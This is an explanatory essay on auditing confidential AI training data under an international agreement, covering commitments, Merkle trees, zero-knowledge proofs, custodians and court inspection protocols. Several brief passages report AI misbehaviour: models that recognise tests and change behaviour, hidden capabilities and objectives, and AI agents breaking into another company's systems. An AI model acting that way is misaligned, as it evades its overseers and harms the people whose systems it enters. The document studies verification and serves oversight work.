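# Neutral custodians and privacy-preserving audit of confidential training data

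## The problem: checking data that nobody may see

A privacy-preserving audit of training data checks a claim about the documents used to train an AI model without showing those documents to the party that wants the answer. Large language models learn from a *corpus*, a stored collection of web pages, books, papers, computer code and other text. During training, software splits the text into tokens (mostly words and fragments of words) and adjusts billions of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the model predicts each next token well. Companies guard their corpora as trade secrets, and governments also have secrets to protect. This has led to interest in a neutral *custodian*, a third party that holds the corpus, a key to it or a fingerprint of it, or that runs the check.

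States need a way to check each other's training data when they want to limit what goes into training and do not trust each other to comply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, picture the United States and China checking each other under a bilateral agreement, with well-resourced state agencies trying to defeat the checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists where training data came from among the things parties could verify today or in the near future.

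Suppose, as a running example, that states A and B each agree not to let anyone train a large model on a listed set of hazardous laboratory protocols. A developer in A has a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 10 billion documents, about 1,500 tokens each, and B must check it. A person reading one document a minute without sleeping would need about 19,000 years, so software has to do the reading, no matter who controls it. If the forbidden material fits in 1,000 documents, it would make up only one ten-millionth of the corpus.

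The *developer* is the party whose corpus is being audited. Many papers call it the "prover", a term from cryptography. The *verifier*, here B, wants to know whether the corpus complies with the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, allows the prover to be a company or the government responsible for it, and the verifier to be the rival government or an international body. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier.

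B has reason to check the corpus as well as question the finished model, because a failed attempt to draw out a protocol is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents cases in which a model did not produce the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked that answer above every wrong one when the experimenters supplied it. A developer can also hide a capability on purpose, as *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models now distinguish a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. More forceful testing can spoil the measurement. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that tests for supposedly erased knowledge often inject new information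 into the model, after which the tester cannot tell what was there before.

There is also some evidence that a rule about data would help. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a model after its main training (unlearning), but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that further training can rapidly undo the removal, and that filtering the corpus beforehand holds up better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites an experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights in which blocklist filtering was ten times more resistant to hostile retraining than the best safeguards added afterwards. Most leading laboratories already do some filtering for safety, but B has no way to know whether A's developer did.

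### What each side wants to hide

The developer's most valuable secret may be its data mix, meaning the proportions of code, mathematics, books and web text and the rules for choosing among them. Finding a good mix takes many expensive experiments, which a competitor could skip by copying it. Licences are sensitive too, because a list of the publishers a company has paid also reveals which ones it has not. The data also contain personal information, such as private messages or medical details in scraped pages, and possibly state secrets, if A's ministries or weapons laboratories contributed text. The UN board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which it considers most acute where even basic facts about a system could reveal something of strategic value.

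B also has secrets. The agreement may name the forbidden protocols, but B cannot find them by searching for their names. It needs actual passages, variants, translations and telltale combinations of steps, and a file of these is itself a dangerous manual. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes this point about tests for biological weapons knowledge, and adds that a developer who knows the test can "teach to the test", for instance by rewording the passages that B will look for. Some of the entries in B's file may also come from spies. If B searches for a procedure that one laboratory in A devised and never published, A learns that B has a source in that laboratory.

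Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which the verifier shows the developer more of its tests. This reassures the developer that the tests are not a disguised attempt to steal data, but it also makes them easier to evade. That risk is too great for the hazard list in this example, so both sides' inputs have to stay secret.

### Hashes, trees and proofs

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a string of 256 bits (32 bytes). The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash without guessing it. But if B suspects that a certain document is in the corpus, B can hash its own copy and look for a match.

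A developer can prevent such guessing by attaching a long random string to the document before hashing it. The resulting hash is a *commitment*, which the developer publishes while keeping the document and the random string private. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals both, and B recomputes the hash to check that nobody has altered the document. A commitment works much like a sealed envelope left on B's desk, but it takes up only 32 bytes however long the document is.

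Ten billion separate commitments would be clumsy to hand over and would disclose the size of the corpus. A *Merkle tree* reduces them to one. For eight documents, the developer computes a commitment to each, hashes the commitments in pairs to get four hashes, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get the *root*, which it publishes. To prove that document 3 belongs to the tree, the developer gives B that document with its random string, the commitment to document 4, the hash that covers documents 1 and 2, and the hash that covers documents 5 to 8. B uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the published one.

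Proving that a document is in a corpus of eight takes three accompanying hashes, and each doubling of the corpus adds one more. A corpus of 10 billion documents, or 15 trillion tokens, takes 34, because 10 billion lies between 2³³ and 2³⁴. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 1,088 bytes. B sees the one document and 34 meaningless strings. The proof shows that a document is present, but B mostly cares about absence, which is a claim about all 10 billion documents and much harder to prove.

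*SciCheck* (2026) is a scheme for checking that a scientist really performed a training run. The scientist gathers saved states of the model into a Merkle tree and publishes the root before a random draw decides which states the verifier will inspect. If the draw came first, the scientist could prepare honest records for only those states. Fingerprints also let a verifier postpone the inspection. In the procedure from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the verifier holds hashes of the training data and the model's weights but sees neither, and a separate computing cluster later runs the agreed tests on the originals.

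A *digital signature* shows who published a message. The signer signs the message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If A's developer signs the root together with the date and the model's name, it cannot plausibly deny a year later that it published the root. Secure enclaves, discussed later, also use signatures, with a chip signing a statement about the software it runs.

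The last tool is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one ball in each hand, hides both from view, swaps them or not, and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours can always answer correctly, while the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is below one in a million. After enough correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is red.

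Cryptographers can do the same for statements about committed data. A's developer could in principle prove that no document under a given root matches a given pattern, without revealing any of the documents. The obstacle is the computation required, which depends heavily on the statement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls proofs about a training run substantially harder than proofs about the use of a finished model.

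### Content, binding and completeness

Suppose that all this works and B receives a trustworthy answer about the committed corpus. A corpus audit by itself establishes only whether that corpus contains the forbidden material. To draw a conclusion about the model, B also needs to know whether the developer trained it on this corpus (*binding*) and whether the corpus includes all the training data (*completeness*). Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction between checks that a declaration is accurate, checks that the declared material has the required properties, and checks that nothing went undeclared. The first two are separate because a developer may, for instance, honestly declare data that contain prohibited biological sequences.

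Checking **content** is already hard, because random sampling, the usual way to reduce the work of an audit, is bad at finding rare documents. If a fraction *p* of the records is bad, *k* random checks hit at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks will expose misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence. In A's corpus, 0.1 percent would be 10 million documents. If only 1,000 documents were bad, the same 3,200 checks would find one in about 1 of every 3,000 audits, and B would need some 32 million checks to get back to 96 percent. B therefore has to search every document, and search inside each one, because unwanted passages often sit in otherwise harmless text, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes. Even a clean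 search would not settle what the model can do, since the same paper notes that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that was seemingly absent from their training data.

**Binding** fails if the developer copies its corpus, deletes the 1,000 documents from the copy, commits to the copy, and trains on the original. Every Merkle path that B requests will check out, and B's search of the copy will correctly find nothing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes the same gap in a protocol for checking a model's computations. The adversary makes the commitment, so nothing guarantees that the commitment matches the true record.

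Choi and colleagues treat this as a problem in its own right, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives the verifier the corpus, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Software derives the starting weights and the order of the documents from a number that depends on the hash of every document, so changing one character anywhere produces a completely different order. The verifier then re-runs a few stretches of training. It also tests whether each checkpoint fits the documents just before it unusually well, since models briefly overfit to what they have just processed. These new tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. However, the verifier sees the data and the weights, which A refuses to allow, and Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to future work.

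Harack writes that existing technology would let developers show that their training data contain no dangerous knowledge. That seems to claim too much if developers would only be showing that their files are clean, since those may not be the files they trained on. His stronger proposal addresses this problem. The training hardware generates commitments to the data in a way the verifier can trust, and the developer must later produce matching data in a facility that both sides oversee.

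**Completeness** is harder still, because B must rule out documents it doesn't know about. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the basic case, in which a developer first trains on a private collection and then continues on the approved one. Choi and colleagues simulated a subtler version by adding extra text to one stretch of a training run. Their overfitting test did not detect the addition, because nobody can test for documents they do not have. Re-running that stretch did expose the addition, even when it was only 5 percent of the stretch. But the verifier has to know which stretch to re-run, and Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few places would escape detection.

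B's case is worse than the ones they tried. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses compute accounting to support claims that something did *not* happen, which means adding up the work of all the chips to show that no room remains for an undeclared job. Yet 1,000 documents out of 10 billion would take up less than one second of a three-month training run, and less than a minute and a half even if the developer repeated them 100 times so that the model retained them. Baker and colleagues say that a rule covering 90 percent of a model's training data is within the scope of their methods, but one covering 100 percent may not be, since a very small amount of computing is enough to break it.

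Recent work tries to record everything as it happens. Cankaya and colleagues propose taps that hash all traffic on the cables into and out of a data centre, so that an auditor can demand the matching data later. Their design focuses on customers' traffic with finished models and relies on physical guards to stop anyone from bringing data in by another route. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records the training run, with a signed chain of records for every update to the weights and random replays to catch false entries. A verifier can ask whether a given sample was used in training and, separately, whether it was left out. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights and report that it made the largest run take at most 1.19 times as long. Their practical version relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with deliberately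 obscured software, which is a poor assumption when the trainer has the resources of State A.

B cannot make up for a gap in one check by putting more effort into another. Baker and colleagues argue that the whole arrangement's chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part, because a developer who intends to cheat will exploit whichever check is least likely to catch it. If B's search would find the protocols 99 times in 100 but B would notice a substituted corpus only one time in 10, the developer will substitute the corpus, and B's chance of catching the developer is about 10 percent.

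## Structured transparency: five separate guarantees

To find an audit's weakest check, B must know exactly which checks the audit needs. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to list them. It uses the term *structured transparency* for an arrangement that enforces an agreement about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. For example, a secret ballot produces a count without showing who voted for whom, and a bomb-sniffing dog can check a suitcase for explosives without revealing what else is in it. B wants a similar arrangement for auditing 15 trillion tokens of training data.

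Such arrangements are hard to build because anyone who receives information can copy it and reuse it. It is also hard to share one fact without revealing others. A barman needs to know only that a customer is old enough, but he sees the whole driving licence because a date of birth cut out of it would not be convincing proof. A trusted overseer can help, but then somebody has to watch the overseer, who knows more than anyone else. Trask and colleagues call this the "recursive oversight problem". *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI and adds an "edit problem", which is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on.

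### What goes wrong without each guarantee

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five guarantees, which they illustrate with a letter. The envelope stops the postman from reading the letter (input privacy). The writer leaves out private details that the recipient could exploit (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote it (input verification), and a wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it (output verification). The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open (flow governance).

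Some exchanges don't need all five guarantees. For smart electricity meters, Trask and colleagues would probably omit both kinds of verification, because nobody gains by falsifying the readings. State A could gain a great deal by falsifying an audit, so State B needs all five.

*Input privacy* lets someone process information without seeing it. Without it, either B's inspectors can read the corpus, which A refuses to allow, or the developer runs the search and can read B's file of hazardous passages. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the need to protect both sides' secrets the "mutual privacy problem" and finds that many proposals protect the developer but neglect the evaluator. For example, two designs based on zero-knowledge proofs assume that the model's owner can see the entire audit.

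*Output privacy* limits what the recipient can work out from the answer. Suppose B never sees a document but may ask how many documents contain a given string. B asks about a line that is common in Python programs and gets a correct count of 1.2 billion. B now knows that about 12 percent of the documents contain Python code, and a few dozen more questions would give it a fair picture of A's data mix, which is A's most valuable secret. The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to answers so that they barely depend on any single record. The noise would protect one person's medical page, but it would hardly change a count of 1.2 billion, so A would also have to limit the questions.

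*Input verification* shows that the data come from their stated source. Without it, the binding problem returns, because A can present a cleaned copy and B will learn nothing about the model by searching that copy. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for remote audits, acknowledges this gap in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. In OpenMined's simplest setup, the auditor has to trust that the owner has not faked or swapped the data.

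Trask and colleagues consider input verification tools, such as digital signatures, perhaps the most promising and least used. Their example is a digital driving licence that proves its holder's age and shows nothing else. This works because the licence was issued by a public authority with no stake in whether the holder can buy alcohol. No independent party has vouched for A's corpus. The developer can sign it, but its signature would be just as valid on a cleaned copy. For training data, input verification therefore has to include binding and completeness, and the evidence for those has to come from the training run.

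*Output verification* shows that the agreed computation produced the answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* writes this condition as Output = Program(Input). Output verification checks that the equation holds, while input verification checks the input itself. Without output verification, the developer could load the true corpus but alter the search program to skip a folder, which would give B a false answer.

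In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a related trick on 1,500 small models, in which the developer sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive for detecting these swaps, and mattered more than extra queries or computing power. The experiment concerned models, not corpora, but it suggests that an auditor who sees only answers would struggle to spot a false one. B would want separate evidence, such as a chip's signed statement of which program it ran.

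*Flow governance* assures everyone with a stake in the information that its use will stay within the agreed limits, and settles who may change the arrangement. Without it, the other four guarantees could hold on the first day of the audit and offer little protection a month later, because B might add the names of A's weapons scientists to its search list, or A might withdraw the search program after an awkward result. Banks handle a similar problem with deposit boxes that need several keys. OpenMined proposes software that gives each data owner a veto over any use of its data.

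A veto lets A block questions designed to extract secrets, but it also lets A refuse fair ones. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that owners could approve or deny every question in OpenMined's deployments up to then. They suggest legislation to make owners cooperate with important research. No legislature has authority over both A and B, so any duty to answer would have to be in their agreement.

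### Which tools supply which guarantees

Trask and colleagues also match the guarantees with tools. Two of these need a word of explanation. A secure enclave is a part of a chip that runs code in encrypted memory closed to the machine's operator. With shared control of keys, several parties must cooperate before anyone can decrypt the data. For the audit of A's corpus, the match looks like this:

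| Guarantee | Custodian | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Differential privacy | Shared control of keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Yes, except from the custodian | Yes, if the chip is sound | Hides the corpus from B, but usually not B's questions from A | No | Stops any one party from decrypting alone |
| Output privacy | Only if the custodian withholds or blurs answers | No | No, since a true answer can still reveal too much | Yes for single records, barely for the data mix | Only if a party blocks the question |
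| Input verification | Only if the custodian observed the training | Shows which data it read, not which data trained the model | Only if the proof also covers the training | No | No |
| Output verification | On the custodian's word | Yes, through the chip's signed statement | Yes | No | No |
| Flow governance | Yes, if its mandate is clear and it obeys | Partly, since it can refuse unapproved code | No | No | Yes |

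An enclave, noisy answers and shared keys would largely provide four of the guarantees, but a cleaned copy of the training data would still pass. The fifth guarantee, input verification, is harder to provide, and every positive entry in its row of the table depends on evidence about the training itself.

### Are answers enough?

OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, a summary of its comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, states that "what auditors really want is access to answers, not data". This is largely true of B, which has no use for billions of web pages. But B has to turn its question into something software can run, without seeing the data the software will search.

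Suppose the developer rewrites scientific papers as short questions and answers before training on them. If B built its search to match continuous passages, the search could miss a protocol that the corpus contains in pieces. Someone browsing the corpus would probably notice the format within an hour. Bucknall and colleagues write that checking whether a dataset contains a given item can help to find copyright violations but is "likely insufficient" for a comprehensive search for harmful content. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing contest in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The winners had the weights as well as the data, so the contest does not show how much the data helped.

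In a similar dispute before a US court, news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright wanted 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and that the court held that a complete analysis required even the seemingly irrelevant ones. OpenAI's proposal would also have required the plaintiffs to trust a search run by their opponent. Output verification could have removed the need for that trust, but the plaintiffs would still have lacked the context in the conversations OpenAI left out.

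B can learn a good deal about the corpus without browsing it freely, which is the best reply to this objection. In OpenMined's method, the owner first prepares a mock dataset with the same structure as the real one but invented values, and the auditor writes and tests a program on it. The owner then reviews the program, runs it on the real data and releases the result. Beers and Toner describe a trial at the video platform Dailymotion in which outside researchers used this method and never saw the underlying data. They found that Dailymotion's recommendation algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

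Mock data would show B that the developer stores papers as questions and answers, if the developer made the mock data honestly, but the developer could leave out anything it didn't want B to see. As the data's owner, the developer would also read B's code, so B would have to keep its hazardous passages in a separate encrypted file, much as the UK AI Safety Institute did with test questions in an enclave trial with Anthropic.

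Staged access goes further by letting the auditor see more as the need becomes clearer. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) says the degree of access should vary with the question. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the European Union's Digital Services Act as having two tiers for researchers who study very large online platforms: publicly accessible data, and restricted data for researchers whom a regulator has vetted.

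The EU's detailed rules also address the browsing problem by requiring platforms to list the kinds of data they hold. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* explains that researchers struggle to write a proposal when they don't know what data exists. However, the list need not be exhaustive, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*, neither the researcher nor the regulator has much opportunity to verify a platform's objection to a request. For A and B, the stages might be an inventory of formats and processing steps, then remote searches, and then, only after a match, cleared inspectors reading the matching passage in a guarded room.

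The developer could also release a small random sample of, say, 1,000 documents. The sample would almost certainly include none of the forbidden documents, but B could use it to see how the developer cuts, cleans and rewrites text, and improve its search. But the sample would also reveal the share of code, or of any other category, to within about three percentage points. A could hide these proportions by drawing the same number of documents from each category, though B would then have to rely on the developer's sorting.

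In the ChatGPT case, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the safeguards that satisfied the court: a limited sample, removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the plaintiffs could use the logs. The plaintiffs had reserved the right to ask for more logs, and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports a later order for 88 million output logs, so A would have reason to fix the size of any sample in advance.

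None of this settles which questions are fair, a matter Trask and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Their tools can enforce an agreed flow of information, but people still have to decide what that flow should be, and they may disagree about whom it should serve. Whoever writes the questions has a lot of power over the result. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed beforehand, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

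This problem is harder for A and B because A cannot judge whether a question is fair if B's search list is secret. The list might contain laboratory protocols, but it might also contain the code names of A's missile programmes. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and tells each side what it needs to know. They expect developers to resist giving up that much control. Both states would also have to trust an intermediary who knew the secrets of each.

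## What a custodian can hold: copies, keys, fingerprints or access

How much a custodian has to know depends on what it holds. A single search at the end of training would need a custodian only briefly, but B's list of hazardous passages will grow, and a dispute about a model may start years after training. Someone must therefore keep the data, or at least evidence of it. A custodian can hold a full copy of the corpus, an encrypted copy whose key several parties share, a sealed copy that stays on the developer's premises, or only a fingerprint. It can also hold no data and instead send an examiner to read the corpus inside the company under a duty of secrecy.

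Storage hardly limits what a custodian can hold. At about 4 bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which fit on three 20-terabyte hard drives. A 10-gigabit network line could transfer them in under 14 hours. A thief could copy A's corpus just as easily and carry it out in a briefcase, so theft is the main risk wherever a readable copy exists.

### A full copy in escrow

Under escrow, the developer deposits the corpus with the custodian, who may use or release it only under agreed conditions. The custodian hashes every document and checks that the result matches the Merkle root the developer published when it trained the model. This takes about 17 hours at one gigabyte a second. To audit the corpus, B sends the custodian its search program and hazard list. The custodian runs the search on a computer with no network connection and reports only the agreed answer. If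 B claims that a matching passage is a forbidden protocol and the developer says it is ordinary chemistry, the custodian can read the document. The developer cannot stall the audit by withholding the corpus, because the custodian already has it.

In return, A has to trust the custodian for as long as the data matter. If someone copies the drives, the originals stay in place, so the custodian may never notice the theft, and A cannot get the copy back. If the custodian stores B's hazard list beside the corpus, the same theft exposes both sides' data.

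Holding a copy of the data doesn't prove that the model was trained on it, and Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) argue in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that a trusted auditor isn't enough to solve this binding problem either. Their system, Arc, produces a short cryptographic receipt during training that ties the model to its data, and the auditor checks the receipt later. They have in mind projects such as several banks training a credit model together. A's developer, by contrast, supplies the data and trains the model alone, so under any form of custody B would want the receipt to come from equipment the developer doesn't control.

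### An encrypted copy with a split key

The developer can instead encrypt the corpus before depositing it and divide the key among several holders. The key is only 256 bits long, and a method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979 lets the developer choose how many holders must cooperate to rebuild it. For example, if the key is the number 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it, the developer picks a random slope, say 17, draws the line *y* = 42 + 17*x*, and gives each holder one point: (1, 59), (2, 76) or (3, 93). Any two points determine the line, which meets the vertical axis at 42. One point alone does not determine the key, because lines through it can meet the axis at any height. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime number so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders, the developer uses a parabola, because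 it takes three points to determine one.

If *k* of *n* holders must cooperate to rebuild the key, a thief has to corrupt *k* of them, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block an audit by refusing or by losing their shares. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, each gain in secrecy brings an equal loss of reliability. If A, B and the custodian hold one share each and all three must cooperate, A alone can block every audit. If two are enough, B and a bribed custodian can read everything without A's knowledge. Five holders in five countries, any three of whom can rebuild the key, would do better, since it would take three of them either to steal the corpus or to block an audit.

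Unlike a readable copy, the encrypted deposit needs an extra check, because well-encrypted data look like random noise. The developer could deposit noise, and nobody would know until the first audit. Decrypting a few random blocks could miss the tampering, because the developer needs to spoil only the part with the 1,000 forbidden documents. The key holders therefore have to rebuild the key once in a guarded room, decrypt everything, and compare the data's Merkle root with the published one.

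For an audit, the key holders meet again, rebuild the key on an isolated computer, run B's search and wipe the machine. A copy of the key might survive, so the custodian should encrypt the corpus again under a new key afterwards. A dispute about one document should not require opening all 60 terabytes, so the developer could divide the corpus into 10,000 blocks of 6 gigabytes, each with its own key. The holders would then open only the block in question.

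A holder may also refuse to take part. Lycklama and colleagues require that an audit reveal who disrupted it, since otherwise a cheater could stop audits without consequences. In their design, several computers each hold a share of the data and carry out the audit jointly, so no computer ever has all of it. They warn that this kind of computation scales extremely poorly with the number of parties.

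### A sealed copy on the developer's premises

A would be most comfortable if the data never left its territory. The developer could write a copy onto drives in a room in its own data centre while the custodian's staff watch and recompute the Merkle root. The staff then disconnect the drives and shut them in a cabinet with two locks, one for each side, protected by seals and cameras. At an audit, both sides unlock the cabinet, the search runs in the room, and only the agreed answer leaves. In a dispute, inspectors from both sides read the contested document on a screen in the room.

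In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya adopts the same rule for a wider system of checks on data centres. Confidential data do not leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Cankaya assumes that seals will not stop a capable state and wants cameras, sensors or vetted guards to watch the equipment continuously.

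This arrangement adds little risk of theft, since the developer already keeps the same data next door, but it gives A control of the site. A can expel the guards, cut the power or report a fire, and B will know that something went wrong but not what was in the corpus. B's hazard list also has to enter a room in A, where a hidden camera or a tampered-with computer could capture it.

### A fingerprint only

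The custodian can also hold only the 32-byte Merkle root. The developer sends the root at deposit and keeps the data. For an audit, the developer brings the corpus to an agreed facility, where software recomputes the root before running B's search. In a dispute about one document, the developer discloses only that document and its Merkle path.

No one can steal the corpus from such a custodian, because the custodian doesn't have it. A and B can also give the root to a dozen institutions or print it in a newspaper, so that bribing one holder to change it achieves nothing.

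But a root cannot bring back data that the developer has destroyed. A court could use a fingerprint of the deleted material to reject a doctored replacement, but it could not search the original. Deletion is a practical risk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about, among other things, its deletion of material from Library Genesis, a shadow library.

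The agreement therefore has to say what happens when the developer cannot produce a document. Cankaya describes the difficulty as one of attribution, since a failed match may come from cheating, a stray bit flip or a software fault. If B treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if B excuses faults too readily, a cheater can pass off violations as faults. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

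For A's corpus, the tolerance for lost documents has to be tiny. Even one in ten million would let the developer lose exactly the 1,000 documents that matter. B could reasonably insist that any document the developer fails to produce counts as forbidden, because a spare copy of 60 terabytes costs very little compared with a training run. The developer should also keep the separate commitments to all 10 billion documents, about 320 gigabytes, so that after a real disk failure it can show which documents it lost.

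### A resident examiner

An examiner can audit the data without the developer depositing anything, but needs a desk, a security clearance and a signed confidentiality agreement. The examiner opens files, talks to the engineers and sends the custodian a report in an agreed form. This would catch things that a fixed search misses, such as protocols rewritten as questions and answers. In a dispute, however, it would be the examiner's word against the developer's, unless a fingerprint shows that the files are still the ones the examiner read.

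Reading alone will not find the protocols either. An examiner who read one randomly chosen document a minute for a working year would have only about a 1.2 percent chance of coming across a forbidden one. The examiner also has to run searches, and contributes most by noticing what to search for.

The duty of secrecy is also hard to enforce, because nobody can erase what an examiner remembers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), writing mainly about access to models in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site evaluation the preferred format but currently unfeasible. They recommend secrecy agreements alongside physical and technical safeguards, and national bodies that accredit evaluators. Cankaya suggests that the state under inspection could require teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another. A team is harder to bribe than one person, but using one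 means more people know A's data mix.

### When the custodian fails

The five forms fail in different ways:

| What the custodian has | Robbery | Coercion by a government | Bribery | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The thief gets the whole corpus | The government gets the whole corpus | One insider can copy the data or report a false result | A cannot confirm that every copy is gone |
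| Encrypted copy, split key | The thief gets noise, unless enough key shares leak later | The government needs power over *k* holders | The briber needs *k* holders | The audit survives if the encrypted copy and *k* shares do |
| Sealed copy in A | The thief must get past the developer's own security | A can seize or destroy the copy | A guard can let the developer swap the drives | The copy stays with the developer, unguarded |
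| Fingerprint | The thief gets nothing useful | The government gets nothing useful | Other holders' copies expose a changed fingerprint | Other holders still have it |
| Resident examiner | The thief gets the examiner's notes | The government can press the examiner to talk or keep quiet | The examiner can sell secrets or hide a match | The examiner's knowledge is hard to hand over |

A fingerprint and a sealed copy in A work well together. The fingerprint lets B detect a swap of the drives, and guards at the sealed room prevent A from destroying them secretly. A could still destroy them openly, for instance if it expected to fail an audit. An encrypted copy abroad would protect B against this, but A would have to worry about the key holders for as long as the corpus stays valuable, so I expect A to accept the fingerprint and sealed copy more readily.

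### How lawyers have inspected OpenAI's training data

Parties to copyright lawsuits have used several of these arrangements. In 2024 a group of authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company on terms for viewing its training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge in California adopted the terms, which provide for a secure room and a computer isolated from the internet and other networks. The room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and according to Futurism, OpenAI had never before let outsiders see the data.

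The full text of a similar protocol, for Microsoft's data in the New York case, is public in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025). It covers data used to refine OpenAI's models after their main training. The inspectors give five days' notice, show identification and sign a log. They work on a secured laptop in a room without phones or cameras, and Microsoft may watch from outside to prevent copying. They may write down statistics, such as the number of hits, but may not copy training data into their notes or encrypt the notes. To take a passage out, they save it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. Microsoft then has seven business days to produce it or object, and the court decides if the two sides cannot agree.

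The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson negotiated nearly the same terms with Anthropic in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). Their version adds a directory of the data with short descriptions of its layout, which would help an auditor who doesn't know what to search for.

Neither protocol requires a fingerprint of the data. The inspectors see what the company says it trained on, and the court may punish a company that lies. B would instead need a commitment made during training, especially since five days' notice is enough time to swap 60 terabytes of data.

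In a joint letter to the court of 1 November 2024, the News Plaintiffs in the New York case, led by The New York Times and the Daily News, reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of inspecting OpenAI's data. They said their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of their works, but were "nowhere near done". OpenAI replied in the same letter that the plaintiffs' consultants had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches. It said it had organised several hundred terabytes of text for them, built a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one), and loaded tens of gigabytes of the plaintiffs' own data onto it. A newspaper can give OpenAI its published articles to search with, but B could not load its hazard list onto a machine that A's developer runs.

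On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the two virtual machines the plaintiffs were using. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge they had no reason to think it was deliberate, MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reports. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024) adds that OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure and file names, so the plaintiffs could not use them to trace where their articles appeared in the training data. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says instead that the plaintiffs had asked for a change to the machine, that the change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive on which they should not have stored results, and that they only had to run their searches again.

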